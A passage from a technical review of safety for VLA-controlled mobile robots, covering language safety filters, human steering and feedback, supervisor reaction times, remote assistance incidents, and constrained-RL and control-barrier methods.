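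The simpler version of the filter allows the planned command if its predicted margin stays above 0.25, the robot's radius in metres, and otherwise switches to the safest manoeuvre it has found. A smoother version picks the command closest to the planned one that doesn't reduce the margin too quickly. The printed condition for this is $V'-V\ge-\gamma V$, where $V'$ is the score under the new command and $\gamma$ is 5. Taken literally, it would accept commands with a negative score. Feng and colleagues more likely intended $\gamma$ as a rate per second, in which case, at 20 commands a second, each command could reduce the margin by at most a quarter.

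The system was tested in simulated homes, gardens and halls, with five runs of up to 35 seconds for each instruction. It was compared with a second system that avoided collisions but ignored the instructions.

| Instruction | Runs | Obeyed, with language filter | Obeyed, collision avoidance only | Obeyed and reached goal, with language filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of an area | 20 | 100% | 25% | 90% |
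| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 80% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 93% | 17% | 90% |
| Two rules at once | 15 | 93% | 33% | 73% |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 100% | 0% | 60% |

In total, the robot followed the instruction in 107 of 110 runs with the filter and in 35 without it. In 14 of the 17 failed runs with the filter, the robot followed the instruction but didn't reach its goal in time, usually because the forbidden area on its map was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner. A robot that freezes may block a doorway, though this is better than hitting someone.

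In a cluttered office, a small TurtleBot then received the instruction about the standing desk. It went around the desk, whereas the system without the filter tried to take a shortcut under it.

These tests show that a controller can enforce an instruction, but not that someone can stop a robot in time by talking to it. The person gave every instruction before the robot set off, and the surroundings were static. Feng and colleagues report delays of 2 milliseconds for the simpler filter and 10 milliseconds for the smoother one, but they don't report how long GPT-4o or the vision models take. If those took two seconds together, a robot moving at the simulated top speed of 1.5 metres per second would travel three metres before the rule took effect. A spoken warning would also need speech recognition, which the system doesn't include. Instructions of this kind are better suited to standing rules,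 such as keeping away from a hospital bed, than to urgent warnings.

The filter accepts commands from any source, so in principle it could correct a VLA model's commands before they reach the wheels. The results might be worse than in these tests, however, because the planner in the tests already routed the robot around the forbidden areas and the filter only had to correct the remaining errors. A VLA model that wasn't given the rule could keep steering toward the desk while the filter kept stopping the robot.

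### Steering a VLA model's own actions

A person can also influence a VLA model by supplying part of an action and letting the model complete it. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) demonstrates this with π0-FAST on a robot arm, without retraining. The model generates each short movement as a sequence of tokens, from overall direction to fine detail. When a user presses an arrow key, a program converts the direction into the same kind of tokens and puts them at the start of the sequence. The model then generates the rest.

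The number of inserted tokens determines how much control the person has. With one token, the arm went to the intended block in 38% of trials, and with two it did so every time. With six it began to overshoot and took a less direct route. Tokens inserted later in the sequence steered the arm less effectively, because the model had set the general direction by then.

Seven users tried the method on two household tasks. When they steered, the success rate for putting a toy banana in a drawer and closing it rose from 10% to 72.5%. The second task, swapping two sponges between plates, requires the robot to remember where each sponge started, and π0-FAST has no memory. Steering raised the share of necessary moves it completed from 16.7% to 93.8%. Without steering, it never completed the whole task. Chan and Kao also noticed that the model made the arm close the drawer gently, although the key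 presses alone would probably have slammed it.

On a pavement, this sharing of control could help a robot choose which side to pass someone on. It is less suitable for an emergency, since the model can still steer back towards its own preference. Chan and Kao also warn that generating tokens one at a time is slow, and that other kinds of model may be better for time-sensitive tasks.

Models that use flow matching have no tokens to replace, but Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, steer them in a similar way. The user draws a line or a point on the camera image, or gives a rough direction. A small separate model turns this into a draft movement $a$, and the system mixes the draft with random noise $\epsilon$:

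$$z=(1-\gamma)\,a+\gamma\,\epsilon$$

The main policy then turns $z$ into a finished movement, as it normally does with pure noise. The robot follows the draft exactly at $\gamma=0$ and ignores it at $\gamma=1$. The system starts with a low $\gamma$ and raises it each time the robot replans, which gradually returns control to the policy. The arm followed the user's guidance in at least 97% of interventions with each of three policies.

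A line drawn on a camera image corresponds even more naturally to a navigation model's waypoints than to an arm's movements. But drawing takes time, and the gradual return of control assumes that the policy will behave sensibly once it is past the difficult spot. That assumption is reasonable when the task involves a slice of bread and a toaster, but if a pedestrian is still in the way, the policy might resume the approach that made the operator intervene.

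### Instructions that make matters worse

Giving a VLA model a new instruction is the simplest way to steer it, since it already accepts language, but the results are unreliable. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) explain in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* that two instructions with the same meaning can produce very different movements, and that the model may ignore the wording altogether or lack the skill it describes. A well-meant correction can therefore make the robot perform worse than it would have with its original instruction.

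Jeong and colleagues trained a second model to supply instructions while a VLA model controlled an arm. No person gives feedback during the run, but the method addresses a problem any human instructor would face: knowing when to say nothing. The researchers tried many wordings on the robot and recorded how much each one raised or lowered the success rate. Another network learned to predict this change from the first camera image and the task, and the system uses the second model's instructions only if the predicted change exceeds a threshold.

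The threshold comes from test cases in which steering had made things worse. With 100 such cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is set just above the predictions for 90 of them. For new cases of the same kind, the system should then steer in at most about 10% of those where steering would do harm.

In simulation, the system without this calibration steered in 38.9% of the cases where it should not have steered, and calibration cut that to 9.3%. On a real arm, calibration cut the rate from 61.1% to 2.2%. The overall success rate in simulation was 70.9% when the system always steered and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold.

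The paper's subtitle calls this steering "mostly harmless", where harm means a lower success rate at the task, not physical injury. The guarantee holds only while new situations resemble the ones used for calibration. The system decides from the first image, before the arm moves, so its decision doesn't account for later changes. A navigation version would have to decide again whenever someone new came into view, and engineers would need calibration data in which instructions had made a robot drive worse near people.

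The unreliability probably carries over to navigation, since it comes from how VLA models learn the link between words and movements. For anything safety-critical, this favours the approach of Feng and colleagues, who turn the person's words into an explicit rule that someone can read and check. The controller then enforces that rule whatever action the policy outputs.

### This collision and the next one

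Immediate correction can prevent an imminent collision if the person reacts early enough for the robot to stop. But it does not update the policy, so that robot and every other robot running the same model will approach the next pedestrian in the same way. The language filter is a partial exception because it keeps an instruction on its list of active rules after the moment has passed. However, the rule applies only to that robot and covers only what the person thought to mention.

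Learning from takeovers, by contrast, can reduce the need for later supervision. The corridor robot needed seven minutes of supervision and then drove past people without help. During those seven minutes, though, the learning could not have prevented a collision if the supervisor had reacted too slowly. A recording of the accident might have improved only the next version of the policy. A filter that needs no human input could provide some protection during training.

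The same human effort can serve both mechanisms. Zou and colleagues kept the runs that people had guided with sketches, then trained the policy on an equal mix of those runs and the original demonstrations. After two or three rounds on three tasks with π0.5, the average success rate rose by 15.5% and the number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60. First-time users with five minutes of instruction made about as much progress on the bread task as experienced users, but had to intervene more often.

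Guided runs often contained hesitations and detours even when they succeeded, and training on all of them made the robot's movements jerkier. Zou and colleagues therefore kept only the runs that resembled expert demonstrations and did not take much longer. On a pavement, that rule could discard runs in which a person made the robot wait for someone to pass, so engineers would need a measure of quality that doesn't treat waiting as a fault.

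## Studies of people who supervise and rate moving robots

A takeover or spoken correction helps only if the person notices the problem, judges it correctly and acts in time. Most of the trials described so far measured what the robot learned, not how well the supervisor performed. There is less research on supervisors, and the best-documented evidence about their attention comes from automated cars, not VLA models.

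### Ratings with and without a prompt

At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues tested whether people give more informative ratings when they choose the moment themselves or when a system asks them (*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. The humanoid stopped automatically if it came within a metre of anyone.

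A pop-up panel asked whether the robot had kept enough distance from the others, and participants answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group opened the panel whenever they liked. For the other group, it appeared at every third crate the robot took to the belt. After a session of up to 15 minutes, everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work was.

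| | Chose when to rate | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 23 | 21 |
| Ratings per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Approval | 78% | 93% |
| Slope of approval against perceived safety (log-odds) | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Prompting people produced more ratings but fewer negative ones. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 thumbs-down per person with prompts and 1.2 without. Poole and Lee found that negative ratings accounted for nearly all the benefit in their navigation tests, so the smaller, unprompted set of ratings might train a better policy.

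The main finding is that people's ratings followed their answers to the safety questionnaire more closely when they chose when to rate than when they were prompted. For each extra unit of perceived safety on the normalised scale, the odds of a thumbs-up were about 2.9 times as high in the group that chose when to rate, but only 1.07 times as high in the prompted group. The slopes describing this relationship differed by 1.0, with a 95% credible interval of 0.13 to 1.9, which means that the true difference lies in that range with 95% probability, given the data and the model. Starting from the group averages, someone who felt one unit less safe would approve about 55% of the time instead of 78% without prompts, and still almost 93% of the time with them.

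This result is less certain than the interval suggests. The interval is probably too narrow, because the model has no term for some people rating more generously than others. Coroiu and colleagues also left out four people who gave no ratings. They don't say which group these people were in, but someone who has to open the panel unasked is more likely to give none. A participant who chose to complain may also have remembered the complaint when filling in the safety questionnaire ten minutes later, which would strengthen the link without making the ratings any better.

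The evidence on physical danger is weaker still. Coroiu and colleagues measured danger as the inverse of the time to collision, so a robot two metres away and closing at one metre per second scores 0.5. For each rating, they used the highest value in the preceding five seconds. They conclude that unprompted ratings are more sensitive to safety violations, but the interval for that difference, −0.01 to 0.35, includes zero. The sign is also odd, because if the model counts a thumbs-up as 1, the printed estimates mean that approval fell slightly with danger in the prompted group and hardly changed in the unprompted group. The experiment therefore supports a claim about how safe people feel, but not about how much physical danger they are in.

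Coroiu and colleagues write that the prompted answers may have been so positive because the prompt coincided with the completion of a task and because the automatic stop always kept the distance technically "sufficient". A different prompt or question might have produced more complaints.

Both groups gave their ratings while the robot was operating, and nobody trained a policy on them. The study is about when feedback is given and who initiates it, so it doesn't directly compare offline with online training. People can give unprompted feedback without a running robot, as Poole and Lee's ratings of replayed drives show. The result raises the question of whether the annotators of datasets such as CHOP, who judged on request and mostly agreed with one another, would have objected to different paths if they had been standing in the corridor.

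### What earlier studies measured

The same paper reviews 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot. Coroiu and colleagues selected them from 199 records and required each to report effects on both the robot and the person. Half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit the robots' intended users.

Few of the studies measured anything close to safety. One measured perceived safety and one measured trust. Five measured mental workload, usually with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Eight counted how much feedback people gave, but only two checked whether it was correct and one looked at its timing. These studies provide little evidence about how often supervisors miss dangerous movements or how late they respond.

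The review also concludes that human feedback alone can't produce good robot behaviour and that policies first need training in simulation. That seems too general, since PVP4Real needed no such training. However, PVP4Real learned from human takeovers, which contain much more information than a thumbs-up.

### Reading disapproval from brain signals

If asking people for ratings distorts the ratings, and waiting for people to volunteer them yields few, a system could try to detect disapproval without a deliberate answer. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called the error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this response into a reward for a robot arm.

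A small neural network takes a two-second segment of the signal and estimates the probability $p$ that the person has just seen an error. The reward combines $1-p$ with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. For most people, the network classified between 70% and 90% of segments correctly.

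| Reward | Success late in training | Path efficiency | Deviation from ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| With brain signals | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| With detailed hand-written reward | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Adding the brain signals raised the success rate from zero to about 40%. Kim and colleagues call this result comparable to that of the hand-written reward. On average, the hand-written reward still did better on all three measures, although success rates vary so much between runs that its 15-point lead may not be reliable.

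The brain signals came from recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment, and the system replayed them during training. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so software decided which of its movements counted as errors. The experiment shows that a policy can learn from labels as noisy as a brain-signal decoder's, but it can't show that a bystander's brain signals would indicate which paths that person finds too close.

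A noisy decoder would also make a poor emergency stop. Suppose the decoder correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of normal behaviour, and 5% of segments contain an error. In 100 segments, it would catch four of the five errors and raise 19 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Training can average out such noise over many attempts, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would make little progress. If the decoder had to wait for a full two-second segment, even a correct alarm would often come too late.

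### How far a robot travels before it stops

A supervisor with a stop button also acts with a delay. If the robot moves at speed $v$, the person takes $t_r$ seconds to react, the link adds $t_l$ seconds and the robot brakes at $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d=v\,(t_r+t_l)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, travels 2.55 metres before it stops if the reaction time is 1.0 s, the link delay is 0.2 s and it brakes at 1.5 m/s². It covers 1.8 metres of that before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while slowing down.

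If a person steps out two metres ahead and stands still, the robot barely slows before hitting them at about 1.3 m/s. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to notice, decide and press the button within 0.63 seconds. If they take one second, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop even without any link delay. With the link delay included, doubling the braking strength would shorten the stopping distance only to about 2.2 metres, because the robot covers most of the distance before it starts braking. At 1.2 m/s, the robot would stop in time, after 1.92 metres. Supervisors can therefore help more by slowing the robot before a blind corner than by reacting after someone appears.

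The one-second reaction time is an assumption, and studies of robot feedback offer little to replace it with. The DLR experiment recorded ratings but did not report reaction times, and Poole and Lee chose their 0.6-second allowance rather than measuring it. One recorded interval comes from a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car hit a pedestrian. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the operator in the driver's seat looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. This response time of roughly one second is close to the assumed value, but it comes from one person who had been looking away.

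Companies have published better figures for the link between vehicle and supervisor. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven developers of automated vehicles, lists one-way delays. A stop command involves delays in both directions, because the picture has to reach the supervisor before the command can travel back.

| Reaction and link | Total delay | Stopping distance |
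|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s allowance, 0.2 s link | 0.8 s | 1.95 m |
| 1.0 s reaction, 0.2 s link | 1.2 s | 2.55 m |
| 1.0 s reaction, Waymo's US centres (0.15 s each way) | 1.3 s | 2.70 m |
| 1.0 s reaction, Motional (0.30 s out, 0.08 s back) | 1.38 s | 2.82 m |
| 1.0 s reaction, Waymo's centres in the Philippines (0.25 s each way) | 1.5 s | 3.00 m |

The robot stops within two metres only with the fastest reaction, and then with five centimetres to spare. The table shows what would happen if a delivery robot relied on a connection similar to these companies' links to brake for pedestrians, though the companies don't use their links that way. May Mobility's worst-case delay is 0.5 seconds in one direction. If the return trip were as slow, the robot would travel 1.5 metres during the link delay alone and could not stop within two metres however quickly the supervisor reacted.

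### Watching a machine that rarely fails

These calculations assume that the supervisor is watching. The main objection to relying on people is that they supervise reliable machines badly. The Tempe crash is the best-documented case.

Uber was testing a modified Volvo at night with one operator on board when the car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the classification it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also had no way to anticipate someone crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it then suppressed braking for one second. The engineers had added this pause to avoid hard braking at false alarms and to give the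 operator time to take control.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked down again about six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The two-second end of that range looks cautious. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the pedestrian when it left a curve and she came into a driver's normal view, and full braking would have stopped it in about 21 metres. At 44 miles per hour, a driver would have had about 2.7 seconds before the brakes had to act. That is more than four times as long as the delivery robot's supervisor would have had, so attention alone would probably have been enough to avoid the collision in Tempe but might not be enough to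 avoid one on a pavement.

The NTSB called the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. It cites research from air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had removed the second operator from each car about five months before the crash.

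In trials of learning from takeovers, supervisors watched half-trained policies that needed help every few minutes or even seconds, which makes it easier to stay alert. As a policy improves, the supervisor has less to do and becomes more likely to miss the remaining failures. Suppose a robot needs rescuing once in 100 trips and its supervisor misses 5% of those cases, which leaves five accidents in 10,000 trips. If training makes the robot ten times as reliable but the supervisor now misses 30%, three accidents remain. That is a 40% reduction, compared with 90% if the supervisor had still missed only 5%.

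Uber could also have used the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to back up a tired or bored supervisor, but engineers had switched it off during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### Alerts for inattentive supervisors

One reply to the objection is to monitor the person who supervises the robot. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again and installed a camera system that tracked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system immediately alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it gave no figures for how much they improved attention.

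An alert of this kind could have helped in Tempe. If it had sounded after three seconds, the operator would have had about three seconds before the impact, and the car needed roughly the last second for braking. A robot on a crowded pavement would travel 4.5 metres unsupervised during three seconds of inattention. Alerts can restore attention before a danger develops, but they don't shorten reaction time once someone has stepped out. A gaze tracker also can't detect whether a person looking at the road is thinking about it.

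### Robots that ask for help

Another approach is to have the machine request help when it is uncertain, so that people don't have to watch it continuously. Driverless car companies already do this on a large scale through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice.

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its remote specialists can't drive the vehicles, and that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in its own letter that its agents don't monitor cars continuously and that requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time. Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average while the car keeps driving itself, and most requests resolve themselves before an agent replies. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive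 a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the senator's office.

Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas, without anyone standing by to brake. This is significant evidence against the strong form of the claim that navigation near people needs human feedback during execution. The figure is the company's own, and its cars carry far more sensors than a camera-based VLA robot. Still, it suggests that human help during operation can be useful without being the last defence against a collision.

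Remote help can also be wrong. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus loading pupils in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car had first stopped correctly. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that other vehicles then drove past the bus, which prompted the car to send a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car went ahead.

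All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the car followed it. In its report, the office asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence was to blame, but School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that the agent was in Michigan. Waymo's typical delay from its US centres is about 0.15 seconds, which is unlikely to matter when the bus is standing still. Human error seems more likely, though the preliminary findings don't establish the cause.

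The incident suggests that robots should be careful about acting on immediate human corrections. The human in Austin overrode the machine's caution, unlike the one in Tempe, who failed to make up for the machine's mistake. When the vehicle has already stopped and can wait, a second check could reduce such errors. For example, the vehicle could check with another agent before passing anything that resembles a school bus.

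Requests for help also depend on the machine detecting its own uncertainty. The Tempe system's changing classifications could have signalled uncertainty more than five seconds before the crash, but the system did not use them that way. Even if it had asked for help, an answer that took a few seconds might have come too late unless the car had started slowing on its own.

### One supervisor for several robots

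If robots need help only occasionally, one person can serve many of them, and a steady flow of requests might keep that person more alert than watching a single reliable robot. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio doesn't measure workload, because some cars are parked and it doesn't show how often the others request help. All seven companies refused to disclose that frequency to the senator's office.

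Waymo's figures put an upper limit on the average time its agents can spend on each trip. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make about 400,000 trips in that time. That allows at most about 1 minute 46 seconds per trip, including idle time and work after collisions, which is far too little for anyone to watch the whole of an ordinary trip.

The DLR study gives some evidence about the workload of giving feedback on robots, although each participant rated only one robot. Prompted participants gave about 76% more ratings than the others, and the questionnaire found no clear difference in mental workload. The difference was −0.15 on a normalised scale, with an interval from −0.78 to 0.48. This estimate, from 44 people, is too imprecise to support Coroiu and colleagues' conclusion that the extra ratings required no additional effort. Rating a robot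 every third crate is also much less demanding than deciding whether each of ten robots is about to hit someone.

Robots that share a supervisor may also need help at the same time. Suppose each of ten robots needs help once every ten minutes, at unpredictable times, and each request takes 15 seconds to handle. The supervisor is then busy a quarter of the time, so roughly one request in four has to wait. Waiting may be acceptable if the robot has already stopped somewhere out of the way. If it is moving towards a pedestrian and needs someone to stop it, even a one-second wait is too long in the two-metre example.

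## Safety methods that need no person at run time

Human supervisors lose concentration when a robot seldom fails, but a computer can keep checking the robot's next movement many times a second. Automatic methods might therefore make a robot safe to run without anyone watching. Engineers can train the policy to avoid unsafe events, or add a program that corrects the policy's actions as the robot moves.

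### A limit on unsafe events

GRAPE added collision costs to the same score as its other objectives, so finishing the task could outweigh a collision. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and safety apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied it to a VLA model by solving

$$\max_\theta\ J_r(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c}(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b$$

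Here $J_r$ is the expected task reward, $c$ is the safety cost of an action, $b$ is the limit on that cost, and $\gamma$ gives later events slightly less weight. The full version allows a separate limit for each kind of cost.

During training, each unit of cost subtracts $\lambda$ units of reward. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes after every round:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\big)$$

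In the navigation task, a model trained only for task reward had an average cost of about 11.6, and Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of that, or 2.3. With their step size $\alpha$ of 0.035, $\lambda$ rises by about 0.32 in one round when the policy's cost is 11.6, but falls by only about 0.015 per round once the cost has dropped to 1.9. The penalty therefore rises quickly while the robot is unsafe and falls slowly afterwards.

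The training took place in 150,000 simulated homes. A wheeled robot with an arm had to find an object several rooms away, pick up an object in front of it, or do both. A program added a cost of 1 for each of five kinds of unsafe event:

- colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaging fragile items near the one it was handling
- knocking down a precariously placed object
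- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stove

The next table gives the success rate and average cost per run in homes the models had not seen. All four models started from SPOC, a VLA model trained by imitation. FLaRe trains SPOC further on task reward alone.

| Training | Find object | Pick up object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
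| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA's cost, summed over the three tasks, was 83.6% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate averaged about three percentage points higher. A separate group, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), later reran SafeVLA's published models. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, they report costs between 76% and 86% lower for the safety-trained version than for the task-trained one, also with higher success. The improvement therefore seems real, at least in this simulator.

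The method depends on meeting the hazards in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its navigation cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9. None of the five hazards is a person, so this training doesn't teach a robot how to behave around people. The robot also still hit things it had seen and then lost sight of, which on a pavement could include a child who has walked behind a parked car. These collisions accounted for about 60% of its remaining cost in one breakdown.

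The multiplier responds only to unsafe events that occur, so the policy has to make mistakes to learn, which is acceptable in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a variant in which a video model predicts the future costs of an action, partly because ordinary trial and error is slow and leads to unsafe exploration. Evidence from physical robots is limited. Zhang and colleagues ran a trained policy on a two-armed robot and published videos, but they give no success or collision rates for those runs.

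### What an average leaves out

A limit on average cost can still allow a single serious collision. Suppose 99 runs each have a cost of 1, and one run with a hundred unsafe events has a cost of 100. The average is 1.99, which is under SafeVLA's limit of 2.3.

SafeVLA also gives every event the same cost, whether the robot brushes a door or topples a knife. Zhang and colleagues chose this for simplicity and note that severity depends on context. Higher costs for worse events would help but not solve the problem. If a serious collision cost 1,000, a policy could have one in every 435 runs and still meet the limit. At that rate, a fleet that made 10,000 runs a day would have about 23 serious collisions daily.

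In theory, a limit of zero would exclude every violation, because costs can't be negative. But the average cost could then never fall below the limit, so $\lambda$ could only rise, and the robot might learn to stand still. Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk. In the example above, the worst 1% of runs have an average cost of 100, compared with 1.99 for all runs. Zhang and colleagues leave this option to future work.

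SafeVLA reduced extreme cases. Its worst run had about 1/35 the cost of FLaRe's worst run, and none of its runs had a cost above 10. That maximum probably refers to the navigation task, since the average cost for finding and picking up an object was already 8.1. When given tasks it could not complete, SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, retested SafeVLA and counted a run as successful only if it reached the goal without any violation. Its success rate was 59% in navigation, compared with 86.5% in the earlier evaluation, and 34% in finding and picking up an object, compared with 63.7%. Much of the gap is probably due to runs that reached the goal after a violation, though the two evaluations may also differ in other ways.

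### States from which the robot can still stay safe

The delivery robot from the stopping-distance example needs 0.75 metres to stop once its brakes act. Half a metre from a wall, it can no longer brake in time, but a cost that counts collisions is still zero. Tayal and Nambi train a second network, called a safety critic, to recognise such situations. It estimates the smallest safety margin $\ell$ (negative in a violation) along the best course still open to the robot. Feng and colleagues' language filter estimates the same kind of score for one short manoeuvre, while the safety critic's score covers the robot's whole future. If the critic's score is negative, no policy can avoid a violation.

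The critic learns a version of this score for each action, from one recorded step at a time:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

Suppose the current margin is 0.5, the best score available after the action is −0.2, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The action then scores about −0.19, so the critic flags it while the robot is still safe. Li and colleagues describe a more general method, SORL, which instead estimates the probability of a future failure.

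ShieldVLA uses the safety score as a switch during training. If the policy's intended action scores above a threshold, training optimizes only the task reward. Otherwise, it adjusts the policy only to raise the action's safety score. After training, the robot runs the policy without the switch or the critic.

Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA on five simulated benchmarks. In the next table, success means reaching the goal without a violation.

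| Benchmark | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 22%, cost 2.7 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| TurtleBot navigation with OmniVLA | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Finding an object in a home | 59%, cost 1.8 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Finding and picking up an object | 34%, cost 9.0 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

The paper's main results are a 57% average reduction in cost and a gain of 13 percentage points in success. Its table supports the gain in success, but the costs it lists give an average reduction of about 47%. The 57% figure holds only if the cost for the simple car is zero, as the text states, rather than 1.3, as the table shows.

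On the TurtleBot, Tayal and Nambi also used the same critic to apply a penalty in every state, as SafeVLA does. This gave a cost of 7.8 and a success rate of 33%. Most of the reduction in cost therefore came from the critic, while the switch raised success. Separating recovery from the task seems to reduce excessive caution without making the robot less safe.

The formula for $Q$ takes the worst value over time but the average over random outcomes. If a pedestrian stays put 95% of the time, for a score of 0.5, and steps out 5% of the time, for a score of −1, the average is 0.425, and the critic would class the action as safe. ShieldVLA is therefore open to much the same objection as SafeVLA's average wherever people behave unpredictably.

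The margin $\ell$ is another weak point. A vision-language model rates each camera image on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A program combines the ratings using hand-set weights, then calibrates the result against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. On a sample of difficult TurtleBot images taken before contact, even the best version ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tayal and Nambi accordingly describe their safety claims as empirical, and all five benchmarks are simulations.

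### A layer that corrects each command

A runtime safety layer checks the policy's commands, whereas training relies on the policy to act safely in each new situation. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a layer for robot arms. It works with an existing VLA model without retraining.

A vision-language model reads the instruction and the camera image and names the obstacle most likely to be in the way, for example a red milk carton. Another model finds it in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. The program then draws an ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and computes the gap $h$ between them. At each step it solves

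$$u_{\mathrm{safe}}=\arg\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\mathrm{VLA}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge -10\,h$$

where $u_{\mathrm{VLA}}$ is the model's command and $\dot h$ is how fast the gap changes. The result is the permitted command closest to the original. With a gap of 5 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 50 centimetres per second, and with a gap of 1 centimetre at up to 10. A condition of this kind is called a control barrier function.

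The same rule could in principle apply to a mobile robot. If a pedestrian walked towards it at 1.4 metres per second and the gap was 10 centimetres, the rule would allow the gap to close at 1 metre per second at most, so the robot would have to back away at 0.4 metres per second. But the program would need the pedestrian's speed, and Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

The best argument for such a layer is that it reacts faster than even the most attentive person could. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, and the arm's control loop runs 20 times a second. At that rate, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel at most 7.5 centimetres between checks. With 0.75 metres for braking, it could stop within about 0.83 metres of the point where its sensors detected someone, compared with 2.55 metres in the earlier example with a remote supervisor.

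In 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9% when the arm could move and rotate freely, and from 18.7% to 77.9% when the gripper moved without rotating. Task success rose by 10 and 17 percentage points respectively, because the arm knocked over fewer things in its way.

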